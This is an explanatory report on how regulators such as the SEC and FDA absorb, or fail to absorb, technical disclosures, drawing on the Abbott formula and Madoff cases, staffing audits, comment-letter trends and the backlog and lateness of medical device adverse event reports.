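# Information overload and absorptive capacity in regulators that receive technical disclosures

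## What absorptive capacity means for a regulator

Regulators of securities, medicines, banks, aircraft and nuclear plants rely heavily on documents from the companies they oversee, such as annual reports, trial results and incident notices. Many of these regulators collect more than their staff can read, understand or act on. In organisational research, absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside information, understand it and use it. Information overload occurs when more information arrives than the recipient can process in the time available. Both ideas now also matter for AI policy, because governments have begun to require safety documents and incident notices from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

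A complaint about an American infant formula plant is a simple example of the problem. In February 2021 a whistleblower's lawyer wrote to the US Department of Labor alleging that Abbott Laboratories was breaking food safety rules at its factory in Sturgis, Michigan. Three days later the department forwarded the complaint to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inbox for such messages. The coordinator position responsible for the inbox was vacant, and one of the staff covering it archived the email by mistake. The agency took more than 15 months to identify the complaint, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department. Fortune (2024) reported that the complaint came to light only when a journalist asked for it. By then Abbott had recalled formula and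 halted production at the plant, which made about 40 percent of the company's US supply.

The FDA could not confirm that the plant's formula caused any of the illnesses and deaths that complainants had linked to it, so nobody can show that a prompt reading would have saved a child. Complaints about the plant had not overwhelmed the agency either. It recorded 19 consumer complaints that it could tie to Sturgis in the three years before the recall.

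### Five steps from receipt to action

A filing has to get through five steps before it changes anything. The agency must receive it, read it, interpret what its facts imply, connect it with other filings and with what other staff are doing, and act on it. Each of these steps broke down in the Abbott affair or in the failure of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to catch Bernard Madoff, whose investment firm was a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme.

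Even receiving a disclosure can go wrong, as it did twice in the Abbott case. In October 2021 the whistleblower's lawyer tried again, sending paper copies of the complaint by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner. The FDA told the auditors that pandemic staffing problems in the mailroom had probably kept the copies from its senior leaders. District staff received the complaint by email and acknowledged it, but no procedure required them to pass it to senior leaders, who saw it nearly four months later.

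A document can reach the right office and still not be read by the staff who need it. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager sent the SEC's examinations office a detailed complaint about Madoff, and officials there considered the source highly credible. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the complaint then lay inactive for months because no system reminded anyone of it, and when an examination finally began, some of the examiners had not seen it. An examiner on a second examination, which the New York office ran in 2005, testified that he might have read "snippets" of the emails that had prompted it.

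The Washington team then looked for front-running, the illegal practice in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order. A separate tip had suggested it, and managers explained that it was the group's area of expertise. The hedge fund manager had not explicitly mentioned front-running in the complaint, but had asked, among other things, whether the market had enough volume to support the $8–10 billion of trading that Madoff was supposedly doing, and why no independent custodian held the assets. The team had some of the right facts but failed to interpret them correctly, and nobody asked the SEC's investment adviser specialists, who would have known to check the returns and the custody of the assets.

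The clearest example of a failure of connection occurred at the FDA on 20 September 2021. An investigator who had reviewed the Sturgis plant's complaint history began an inspection there that day. The agency also logged a new complaint that day, about an infant who had consumed the plant's formula and had an infection with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young babies. The staff who handled the complaint did not know that colleagues were at the plant, and the inspectors learned of the complaint only after the inspection had closed. Similarly, the SEC's New York examiners learned of the Washington office's examination from Madoff himself.

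Acting on a filing is the last stage at which a regulator can fail. The Washington team planned to request trading data from the brokers' self-regulatory body but never sent the request. The inspector general's consultants concluded that independent trading data would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. At the FDA, 102 days passed between the second whistleblower complaint and the start of the inspection it helped prompt, although a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant accounts for about a month of that.

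Because all five steps must succeed, modest failure rates compound. If each step works nine times in ten and the failures are independent, only 59 filings in 100 lead to the action they warrant. Perfecting one step raises the figure to 66.

### Prior knowledge

The standard definition of absorptive capacity comes from research on innovation in companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. Over 10,000 works cited the idea in its first twenty years, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*.

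Cohen and Levinthal's central claim is that what an organisation can learn depends on the related knowledge it already has. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already hold, so they learn little from material when they lack the background for it. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms acquire such background largely as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing.

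An organisation's absorptive capacity also depends on how knowledge moves between its units, not only on what its employees know. A specialist who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues helps only if those colleagues know enough to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal therefore doubt that a firm can acquire this capacity simply by hiring, since newcomers need time to learn its routines and who knows what.

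The most worrying part of their argument is that an organisation that fails to invest early in a fast-moving field may not recognise later signs that it should invest, and catching up grows more expensive as it waits. They call this "lockout". Oddly, an organisation needs some absorptive capacity to see what more would be worth.

Cohen and Levinthal drew their evidence from the psychology of learning and from firms' research spending, so applying the theory to government offices is an argument by analogy. But the Madoff examinations fit the theory well, because a team that was familiar with front-running interpreted the case as front-running.

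### What changes in a public agency

A regulator seldom makes the product it regulates, so it has to build equivalent experience by reviewing applications, inspecting sites or running its own tests. An agency that merely collects filings builds very little. A regulator also has less choice of sources than a firm does. The law requires companies to send much of what it receives, and those companies have a stake in how officials read it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that some can exploit this position through "information capture", which means using excessive or needlessly complex information to gain control of a regulatory process. An agency that overlooks something useful may not find out until there is an accident, whereas a firm may lose sales.

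As information moves up a hierarchy, superiors also receive progressively refined inferences instead of the raw data. Carpenter discusses this problem in *Internal Governance of Agencies*, a reply to a 2015 article by the legal scholar Jennifer Nou. Nou had argued that agency heads restructure their agencies mainly to process information more efficiently. Carpenter answers that empirical studies repeatedly find leaders reorganising for other reasons, either out of ideology or as a display for outside audiences. He cites Anne Gorsuch, who in 1981 scattered the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement functions among several divisions. If Carpenter is right, a new office for handling reports is weak evidence that an agency has become better at using them.

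Institutions outside an agency also constrain its experts. *U.S. Agency Experts in Shackles* (McGarity and Wagner, 2023) found that the political branches and the courts place numerous, often invisible limits on agency experts, which undermine the agencies' ability to carry out their mandates.

### Legal power and headcount are different things

Regulatory capacity is broader than absorptive capacity and covers the staff, expertise, money, tools and legal powers that a regulator has for its tasks. A regulator can have plenty of some of these and still absorb little of the information it receives.

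The formula case shows that absorptive capacity and legal power cannot replace each other. During the period that the auditors examined, the Abbott plant found *Cronobacter* three times in finished formula that it had not yet distributed. The law did not require Abbott to tell the FDA. Two of the results, from September 2019 and June 2020, stayed in the plant's files until inspectors arrived in September 2021, so FDA staff who were better at reading disclosures could not have acted on them sooner. The FDA did have the power to order a recall of infant formula, but it had no detailed procedure for doing so and had not used the power for several years. In 2026, the recommendation on that procedure was the only one of nine that the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed as open.

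Headcount is a similarly misleading measure of absorptive capacity. The SEC put two teams on Madoff, and neither included people with significant experience of verifying an adviser's returns and account balances. The New York examination began late because managers were waiting for one particular examiner who presumably understood options trading, and they did not try to borrow someone with that knowledge from another office. Staff numbers do matter, and the SEC's head of examinations pointed out that a relatively small staff had to cover a large number of firms. But the examiners assigned to Madoff looked for front-running, and ten more with the same background would probably have done the same.

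### Delay and false alarms

Even expert readers have limited time. Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information consumes its recipients' attention and that they bear most of its cost (extracts in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

Delays can rise abruptly as an office nears its capacity. Suppose an office can process an average of 100 reports a week, one at a time and in order of arrival, and that arrivals and processing times both vary at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(100 − weekly arrivals) weeks. With 90 arrivals a week, a new report has an average of nine others ahead of it. Each takes an average of a hundredth of a week to process, so completing those nine and the new one takes a tenth of a week. With 99 arrivals a week, an average of 99 reports are ahead of the new one, and completing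 it takes a full week.

| Arrivals per week | Average number in the system | Average time in the system (five-day week) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.1 days |
| 80 | 4 | 0.25 days |
| 90 | 9 | 0.5 days |
| 95 | 19 | 1 day |
| 99 | 99 | 5 days |

If an office can process 100 reports a week, a 10 percent increase in arrivals, from 90 to 99 a week, multiplies the average delay by ten, from half a day to a week. The office cannot save idle hours on quiet days for use on busy ones, and near full load it has too few quiet days to clear the backlog. Small changes in staffing therefore also have large effects. An office with 99 arrivals a week that raises its capacity from 100 to 109 cuts the delay back to half a day, while an office with 90 arrivals that loses nine percent of its capacity sees the delay rise to a week. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the delay keeps growing and has no stable average.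 At 105 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by about 260 reports a year.

Few agencies let a queue grow like this. They skim reports or triage them, sorting by urgency or risk to decide which to read in full. The base rate, which is the share of reports that concern a real and serious problem, creates a different difficulty for triage.

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports, of which 10 describe real problems, a base rate of one in a thousand. A screen that detects 90 percent of real problems and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other reports will catch 9 of the 10 and also flag about 500 harmless reports. Officials then have about 509 reports to read, of which about one in 57 describes a real problem. That is much better than one in a thousand, but an official could easily read fifty flagged reports without finding a real problem, and the tenth real problem remains among about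 9,500 reports that nobody will open.

Better detection barely helps here. A screen that caught all ten real cases would still flag about 510 reports. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, with detection unchanged, would reduce the flagged reports to about 59, of which 9 are real. Extra harmless reports would add to the load. At the 5 percent rate, another 10,000 of them, perhaps from defensive reporting (filing mainly to avoid punishment for silence), would add 500 false alarms and no discoveries.

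### Number, difficulty and format

Overload can come from the number of reports, the length and difficulty of each one, or differences between filers' formats. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

A larger number of disclosures lengthens the queue, which an agency can relieve with more readers or better screening. Longer disclosures slow the office down. If the average report takes twice as long to read, an office that could handle 100 a week can handle 50. An agency can split a long document among several readers, but adding readers does not help with a difficult technical argument if none of them understands it. Cohen and Levinthal held that knowledge takes more prior investment to absorb when it is more complex or less targeted to the recipient's needs. A filing that a company wrote for its investors or lawyers may be hard for a safety official to absorb for both reasons.

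Differences in format cause problems mostly at the connection step, when someone has to compare one filing with another. The FDA received 433 adverse event reports on infant formula during the audit period (notices that a product may have harmed an infant or had some other fault), and 225 of them lacked a product lot number, which was optional on the form. Without that number the agency often could not tell which factory had made the product, so several reports about one plant could look like unrelated events. The FDA also kept these reports and its consumer complaints in separate databases, and told the auditors that it lacked the resources to reconcile them.

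A change that reduces one burden on a regulator can increase another. A common template makes filings easier to compare, but it also makes each one longer if every company must complete every item. A higher reporting threshold reduces the number of filings, but the remaining cases are harder on average.

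## The SEC's review of company annual reports

Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the SEC to review the disclosures of every regularly reporting company at least once every three years. The main document is the annual report, which contains a company's audited accounts and its own description of its business, finances and risks. More than 7,400 companies report regularly. The disclosure review programme in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance has just under 300 employees, most of them accountants or lawyers, to review their filings. *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, describes how the staff choose what to review.

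### Required and elective reviews

Each year the staff list the companies due for review under the three-year rule, and they call these reviews required. They also select companies to review sooner because of some risk, and these reviews are elective. The Act requires the SEC to consider companies that have materially restated their results, have unusually volatile share prices, have the largest market values, are emerging companies with disparities in their price-to-earnings ratios, or have operations that significantly affect a sector of the economy. The SEC must also consider any other factor it thinks relevant. An elective review also satisfies the three-year rule, so it postpones the company's next required review.

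The division aims to review each company at least once in any three consecutive government fiscal years, which run from October to September. Two reviews can therefore be almost four years apart. If staff review a company on the first day of fiscal 2023, they can wait until the last day of fiscal 2026 to review it again and still meet the goal.

SEC staff seldom review an entire annual report. Normally an accountant reads the financial statements and related disclosures, along with the quarterly and other reports the company has filed since the annual report, and checks them against accounting standards and disclosure rules. Two of the nine industry offices, those for life sciences and for energy and transportation, completed no full reviews in fiscal 2023 or 2024.

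If staff judge that more information would be material to understanding the company and to an investment decision, they send a comment letter in which they ask questions and suggest better disclosure. Many reviews end without a comment letter. When staff do send one, the company replies, and the exchange continues until staff have no more comments. The SEC later publishes the letters.

The same employees also handle transactional filings, the documents that companies submit when they sell securities, merge or ask shareholders to vote. Staff screen each filing and then review all of it, review only particular issues, or do not review it. In fiscal 2023 and 2024 they screened 9,531 transactional filings and reviewed 3,352, or 35 percent.

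### The share of companies reviewed in a year

Staff completed 6,695 annual report reviews in those two years, about 3,350 a year. That is roughly 45 percent of 7,400 companies each year, or slightly less if any company had two reviews in the same year. The share was higher in fiscal 2016, at about 56 percent, and had been above 50 percent in every year since 2013, according to a Deloitte survey that the law firm Parker Poe summarised in *Recent SEC Comment Letter Trends* (2017).

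A third of 7,400 is about 2,470, so the staff did roughly 880 more reviews a year than the three-year rule requires. These extra reviews let the staff return early to risky companies, and they are the first to be cut when staffing falls. If the total number of reviews fell by 10 percent, or about 335 a year, the extra reviews would fall by 38 percent, because the law requires the staff to keep doing the minimum.

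Accountants in the division reviewed an average of 35 annual reports each in fiscal 2024, or about one every seven working days, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). They also reviewed transactional filings.

### What the 2025 audit found

The inspector general's auditors asked whether the programme met the three-year rule and whether it chose filings by risk. They interviewed staff in every office, surveyed employees, and tested 43 annual report reviews and 55 transactional filings. They picked these cases by judgement, so the percentages apply only to the sample.

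The programme met the three-year rule. The auditors concluded that it also had a risk-based process, but the records often did not show why staff had chosen a company. Only one of the nine industry offices consistently wrote down the risk factors behind its elective reviews. Across all nine, staff recorded the scope of the review (which parts of the filing they would examine) in only about 40 percent of the 43 cases.

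The division had little written guidance on the six risk factors. It drafted instructions in May 2017, but they covered only market value and were still a draft in June 2025. Nobody had settled, for example, how much a share price must move to count as significantly volatile. The division's leaders answered that the managers who choose companies have extensive experience of weighing risk. These managers may well choose sensibly, but without records nobody can check which of their reasons for choosing a company tend to point to real problems, and new employees have little to learn from.

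There is some evidence that the outcome of a review depends on who conducts it. Do and Zhang (2017) found that individual SEC reviewers had distinct styles, which had surprisingly large effects on the contents of comment letters and on companies' costs of responding. Supervisors have limited ability to correct for these differences. A second staff member checks each examiner's work, but GAO found that most of these second reviewers were not supervisors and that the division had no documented procedure for supervisors to verify how staff conducted reviews. Officials said that checking every review would be impractical, and GAO replied that supervisors could check a sample or concentrate on riskier cases.

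The auditors were also worried about departures. Over a third of the programme's managers and staff were eligible for retirement or early retirement in February 2025, and 27 of its 299 employees had since left or agreed to leave. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), the SEC requested the equivalent of 369 full-time staff for the whole Corporation Finance division in fiscal 2026, 14 percent fewer than the 429 it had in fiscal 2024.

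Employees doubted that automation would make up the difference. The auditors sent their survey to 274 of them, and 109 completed it. Only 24 of the 109 believed that any part of the filing process could be automated, and the rest disagreed or did not know. Yet when asked to explain, 49 of the 91 who answered gave examples of tasks that software could do, such as gathering financial ratios or searching the SEC's own systems for information about a company. They objected to automating professional judgement. A contractor had recommended AI for some of this work in 2022, and many of its proposals were still under consideration in June 2025.

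Management accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations. It promised to require staff to record their reasons for elective reviews, to finalize the guidance on the risk factors, and to consider a plan for prioritizing work if staff numbers fell or the workload increased sharply.

### Fund filings and the limits of a completion rate

A different division reviews the filings of mutual funds and other investment funds. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Strengthen Investment Management's Disclosure Review Program* (2026) examined 11,517 reviews that the three-year rule required between fiscal 2022 and 2024. The division met its deadlines in 99.9 percent of them. It reviewed eight funds about five weeks late and sent its comments late to four others. The division itself had found that it missed another 11 funds because of a coding error in the system that lists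 which reviews are due.

That completion rate is weak evidence of how closely anybody read the reports. Thirteen accountants were completing between 4,400 and 4,800 reviews a year, or about 340 to 370 each, and they also helped lawyers with hundreds of other filings. Fund accounts are presumably quicker to check than those of an oil company or a bank, but each accountant was still completing more than one review every working day. The office applied the same scope of review to every fund, whatever its risk, although the law does not specify what a review must contain. Four of the 13 accountants have left since fiscal 2025 began, yet the office's total for that year stayed within the same range. A count of completed reviews cannot show whether the remaining accountants became more efficient or less thorough.

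The audit also found that staff had not always checked filings against information the SEC already had. When outsiders contest the election of a fund's directors, staff are supposed to search enforcement databases for people whom the SEC has suspended or barred. They had skipped the search in 16 of the 25 cases that needed one. Staff called this an oversight, and the office clarified its procedures during the audit.

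### What happens when the staff are busy

Two studies use changes in the SEC's workload to test whether workload affects the quality of review. The first, *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019), compares the number, scope and timing of comment letters in busy and quieter periods. Most annual reports arrive in the early months of the year, because over 70 percent of companies end their financial year in December. When busy, the SEC issued fewer letters, took longer to send them, and concentrated on the most severe cases of noncompliance. The study found no evidence that the SEC missed more of the serious problems.

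This is what good triage would look like. It also suggests that workload itself changes behaviour, because the rush comes from the accounting calendar rather than the SEC. Still, companies that close their books in December may differ from those that do not (many retailers wait until after the holiday season), which could explain some of the difference in letters. The result about serious problems is also less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers cannot count errors that the SEC, the auditors and investors all missed.

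Managers can plan for the seasonal rush, but waves of mergers and stock market flotations are much harder to predict, and the same staff must handle them. In *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020) found that comment letters on annual and quarterly reports were worse when there were abnormally many transactional filings. They judged the letters by the effort that went into them, their content and how companies responded.

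Ege and colleagues also looked at the stock market in the quarter after each exchange of letters ended. When the letters came from the abnormally busy periods, the information gap between investors was wider and share prices responded less to earnings news, which suggests that investors found the reported earnings less informative.

This design is useful because the extra work comes from other companies' deals, not from the quality of the annual report under review. But deals come in waves when markets are doing well, and investors may treat earnings news differently at those times for reasons unrelated to the SEC. The stock market results are therefore less convincing evidence about review than the letters.

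The two studies are compatible, since staff who expect a rush can postpone less serious cases, whereas an unexpected wave leaves them less time for each letter. But the studies measured different things, so the contrast does not prove that predictability protects quality. Neither study shows how many investors lost money because a reviewer was busy.

### Comment letters since the audit

The strain on the SEC's reviewers became severe in late 2025, when a government shutdown stopped staff from working on filings already under review. By the time the government reopened on 13 November, over 1,000 registration statements, the documents that companies file in order to sell securities, had piled up. *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026) reports that, according to SEC staff at a conference in March, first-time filers were waiting about 70 days for initial comments when the government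 reopened. By March the wait was down to around 30 days. Staff had sent first comments on more than 600 filings since the reopening, twice as many as in the same period a year before, with fewer people.

They managed this partly by pausing the annual report reviews. Those have restarted, and staff said they would meet the three-year rule but complete fewer reviews than in earlier years. The August 2025 audit had warned that a rise in filings from new issuers could leave less time for elective reviews. The order of priority makes sense from inside the agency, because a company waiting to raise money complains about a delay, while nobody outside the SEC notices if staff do not look at an annual report.

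Letter counts for the period are hard to interpret. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (Jenkins, 2026) gives counts of letter exchanges about annual, quarterly and similar reports, using data from the firm Ideagen Audit Analytics.

| Year the exchange began | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 |
| 2021 | 545 |
| 2022 | about 960 |
| 2023 | 1,074 |
| 2024 | 975 |
| 2025 | 423 (incomplete) |

The 2025 figure includes only letters that the SEC published by 6 March 2026, and publication was about five months late. Delays began before the shutdown. Jenkins (2025), in *SEC Review*, cites research showing that the lag between the end of a review and the release of its letters grew from 28 days in April 2025 to 100 days in August. A group of law professors blamed staff cuts for the fall in letters. The researcher who measured the lag was more cautious, because outsiders cannot see how many reviews the staff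 conducted or which issues they considered too minor to raise.

Some decline is real, however. Mayer Brown's *Fewer Comment Letters, Sharper Focus* (2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY that found the number of letters fell in the year to June 2025, before the shutdown. The mix of recipients by company size hardly changed. The largest companies received 53 percent of the letters, compared with 54 percent the year before, and the smallest received 22 percent, compared with 21 percent.

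A fall in the number of comment letters does not necessarily mean that SEC staff read less. When letters fell by about 60 percent between 2010 and 2015, Audit Analytics' *Update on SEC Comment Letters* pointed out that companies might simply have become better at financial reporting. Increases are similarly hard to interpret. The number of exchanges in the table nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, but this does not mean that company accounts became twice as bad.

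### Longer reports, and who opens them

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Repetition and boilerplate increased too. Most of the extra length came from new requirements by the SEC and the body that sets accounting standards, and three topics accounted for nearly all of it: fair value, internal controls and risk factors. Deliberate attempts by companies to overwhelm the SEC were therefore not the main cause, although companies may have padded the disclosures that the rules required.

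Length alone does not explain why staff read so selectively. If each of the 7,400 companies filed a report of 50,000 words, the total would be 370 million words, or about 1.24 million for each of the 299 employees. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is around 83 hours, or two working weeks a year. Reviewers need far more time than this to work out whether an accounting choice is defensible, compare it with the company's other statements, and argue about it by letter. Halving a report's length would therefore cut their work by less than half, unless it also made these tasks easier. Machine-readable financial data might make them easier, and a later section reviews the evidence.

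Outsiders can sometimes observe which filings officials open. The SEC publishes log files for EDGAR, its public database of company filings, which show the documents users requested and roughly which internet addresses the requests came from. In *IRS Attention* (2017), Bozanic, Hoopes, Thornock and colleagues used requests from the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to measure its interest in companies' public reports and study how that interest changed with the rules on tax disclosure. These requests show that regulators may read documents that companies wrote for somebody else.

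A download shows only that a person or an automated program retrieved a file. An official who downloaded it may have read one table or nothing. The logs are also a poor guide to what the SEC's own reviewers read, because reviewers can use internal systems. But the logs record behaviour as it happens, which surveys and an agency's own description of its priorities do not.

### Whether selective review is a sensible use of staff

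The SEC can reasonably read fewer than half of the annual reports each year. Most companies change little from one year to the next, each has an outside auditor, and a regulator that read everything equally closely would spend most of its time on accounts with few problems. The fund reviewers come close to doing that, and their inspector general urged them to be more selective. The SEC can also reasonably put transactional filings first, since investors will soon make decisions based on them. Johnson, Lisic, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *SEC Comment Letters on Form S-4 and M&A Accounting Quality*, studied the filings that companies make when they issue shares in a merger. When a filing had drawn a comment letter, the merged company was less likely to restate its accounts later or to write down the value of what it had bought. The SEC does not send letters at random, so this does not prove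 that the letters caused the improvement. But if staff tend to write to the companies with the worst filings, the true benefit could be larger than the comparison shows.

The division does not publish its selection criteria beyond the factors in the Act, because a company that knew it would escape review might take less care. That is a reason to keep the criteria from companies, but it does not explain why most offices failed to write down their reasons for their own use.

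The case for selective review therefore depends on whether staff select well, which the SEC is well placed to test. The three-year rule requires staff to review companies that nobody has singled out as risky, and these reviews are close to a control group. Staff judgement is adding something if elective reviews find material problems much more often than required reviews do. With similar rates, managers could choose companies at random and lose very little. The 2025 audit does not report this comparison. Elective reviews may also be more thorough, which would skew the results, and this is one practical reason for staff to record the scope of every review.

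## Unread and unanalysed adverse event reports at the FDA

The FDA receives about 6 million adverse event reports a year. They arrive whenever something goes wrong, so the FDA cannot plan for them the way the SEC plans for annual accounts. Many describe faults the agency already knows about, and a few are the first sign of a defect that could kill people.

Two databases have held most of these reports. The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) covers drugs and therapeutic biologics, such as antibodies. The Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE) covers medical devices.

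### Who reports and who reads

A drug company must report a serious adverse event to the FDA within 15 calendar days if the drug's label does not mention it. Most other events go into periodic reports. Doctors and patients may also report events, but the law does not require them to. Clinical reviewers in the FDA's drug and biologics centres evaluate the reports.

A device manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the event requires urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Manufacturers submit more than 95 percent of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database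 of device reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The company that made a device therefore usually decides whether a complaint about it is serious enough to report.

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes how the FDA processed device reports at that time. A contractor entered each report into a database, and a safety analyst, generally a nurse or an engineer, checked it for signs of serious risk. These analysts had narrow experience of new technology and no input from the colleagues who had reviewed the device before it went on sale, partly because the two groups worked in different buildings.

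The number of device reports has grown greatly. The earliest figures in the table come from GAO's *Medical Devices*, and those for 2003 and 2007 come from the Institute of Medicine. The average for 2015–2019 is calculated from a total in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, and the 2022 figure comes from an investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette.

| Period | Device reports a year |
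|---|---|
| Before mandatory reporting | about 2,500 |
| First three years of mandatory reporting | about 18,000 |
| 2003 | 72,866 |
| 2007 | 150,210 |
| 2015–2019 (average) | about 1 million |
| 2022 | about 3 million |

### The 2009 audit of device reports

In October 2009 the HHS inspector general published an audit of how the FDA's device centre had handled adverse event reports from 2003 to 2007. In a summary for Congress, HHS OIG (2010) said the centre did not use the reports systematically to detect and address safety concerns. In each of those years, analysts read fewer than a third of the reports within 30 days and fewer than half within 60 days.

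Even those figures overstate the FDA's performance. *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (Shapiro, 2010) points out that they cover only the reports that the FDA assigned to an analyst, and that it assigned just 10 percent of malfunction reports. Analysts read fewer than 1 percent of the urgent five-day reports within five days of receipt from 2003 to 2006, and 6 percent in 2007.

Manufacturers sent only 54 urgent five-day reports in 2007, about one a week, so the number of these reports cannot explain why staff read them late. Staff probably read them late because nobody reliably separated them from the other 150,000 reports. The auditors could not tell from the records whether the centre met its own 96-hour target for high-priority reports.

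Many of the reports were also hard to use. Half of the reports manufacturers filed in 2007 lacked identifying details such as a model number, and 11 percent did not describe what had happened. Analysts generally raised late reporting with a manufacturer only when it was pervasive, and then usually by phone, according to HealthLeaders' *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009).

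ProPublica found that about 20 people had the job of reading device reports around this time. Their software could not run comprehensive searches, and reviewers often noted the most alarming cases on Post-its stuck to their computers. With 150,000 reports a year, each reader had about 7,500, or 30 every working day. To keep to that load in 2022, the FDA would have needed about 400 readers, but it did not tell ProPublica how many it had.

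Growth in volume only partly explains the problem, because auditors had found similar weaknesses when there were far fewer reports. When the FDA was receiving 18,000 reports a year, GAO found that FDA analysts had no procedural guidelines and lacked skills in automated data processing. In 1997, GAO concluded in *Medical Device Reporting* that the system was not giving the early warning Congress had intended.

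The 2009 audit's main conclusion rests on a lack of records, so analysts may have acted on some reports without documenting it. Shapiro, a lawyer, acknowledges this but argues that the FDA should have to prove that it uses the reports. He proposes abolishing malfunction reports, which make up most of the volume, so that staff can concentrate on deaths and injuries.

The FDA promised a review protocol and a new device database by the end of 2010, which would make late and incomplete reports easier to spot, according to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*. The inspector general later found that the agency had still not fully carried out the recommendations, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

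Drug reports had also piled up. *FDA Faces More Tech Hurdles After Clearing AERs Backlog* (Karlin-Smith, 2014) reports that the FDA had cleared that backlog by June 2014, but that more technical problems lay ahead and Congress was watching.

The agency also tried to get reports into its systems faster. In August 2009 it proposed that device manufacturers file electronically, and companies asked for more time. It adopted electronic filing rules for both devices and drugs in 2014, and they took effect the following year. Electronic filing saves typing and makes searching easier, but someone still has to interpret the reports.

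### Millions of reports outside the public database

In the late 1990s the FDA began letting some device makers report well-known problems in bulk. Under this alternative summary reporting programme, companies filed quarterly reports that used standard codes instead of written descriptions. The idea was sensible because analysts learn little from repeated descriptions of the same fault, and codes are enough to show whether a known problem is becoming more common.

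But these reports did not appear in MAUDE, where doctors and researchers looked for them. The FDA said their format was incompatible with the public database. From 2017 it required a companion report in MAUDE that gave the number of events. A recent FDA commissioner had not heard of the programme, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*.

In 2019 the FDA acknowledged that it had received nearly 10,000 reports about surgical staplers through the programme, while the public database, MAUDE, held 84 reports of stapler-related harm. A surgeon who searched MAUDE would have concluded that staplers hardly ever failed. After journalists publicised the problem, an FDA advisory panel recommended moving staplers to a higher risk class.

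The programme also received ineligible reports. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 176 reported deaths, 59 of them ineligible because the rules allowed only certain deaths involving older heart valves. Companies appeared to have corrected only eight of the 59 in later summary reports. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001 percent of all reports and that it normally asked the manufacturer about them.

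The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the data. Press accounts give three different totals, which are compatible:

- 1.1 million is the number of incidents since 2016, which journalists reported before the release.
- More than 6 million is the FDA's count of all reports since 1997, as MedTech Dive reported.
- 5.7 million is the KFF Health News count, which includes each report number only once. It may be too low, because some companies used the same number for several events.

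A successor programme still accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries, and the summaries appear in the FDA's MAUDE database. About 87 percent of device types are eligible for the programme. One entry can represent more than a hundred events, so anyone who counts entries will underestimate how often a device fails.

### How many reports arrive late

FDA analysts cannot read an adverse event report until the manufacturer sends it. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) measured how long manufacturers took in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, published in The BMJ. For each of the 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

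| Time from company's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

A total of 600,497 reports, or 13.5 percent, were late, and these include 1,004 deaths. The headline figure in BMJ Group's press release, *Over 1.2 million medical device side-effect reports not submitted within legal timeframe*, is twice as high because it also counts reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Without those reports, the late share is 16 percent.

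ProPublica reported that one in eight device reports in 2022, more than 232,000, missed the deadline. That share is close to the 13.5 percent in the BMJ study, but ProPublica's figures imply a total of about 1.9 million reports, and the FDA received 3 million that year. The larger total may include follow-up reports and reports from hospitals and patients.

Becton Dickinson (25.2 percent), Medtronic (19.5 percent) and Dentsply (10.1 percent) together sent 54.8 percent of the late reports. A separate finding is that 13 devices accounted for 50.4 percent of the late reports. Some accounts combine the two findings, as if the three companies had made all 13 devices. Big companies file more reports of every kind, so the manufacturers' shares do not show that these three were the least punctual for their size.

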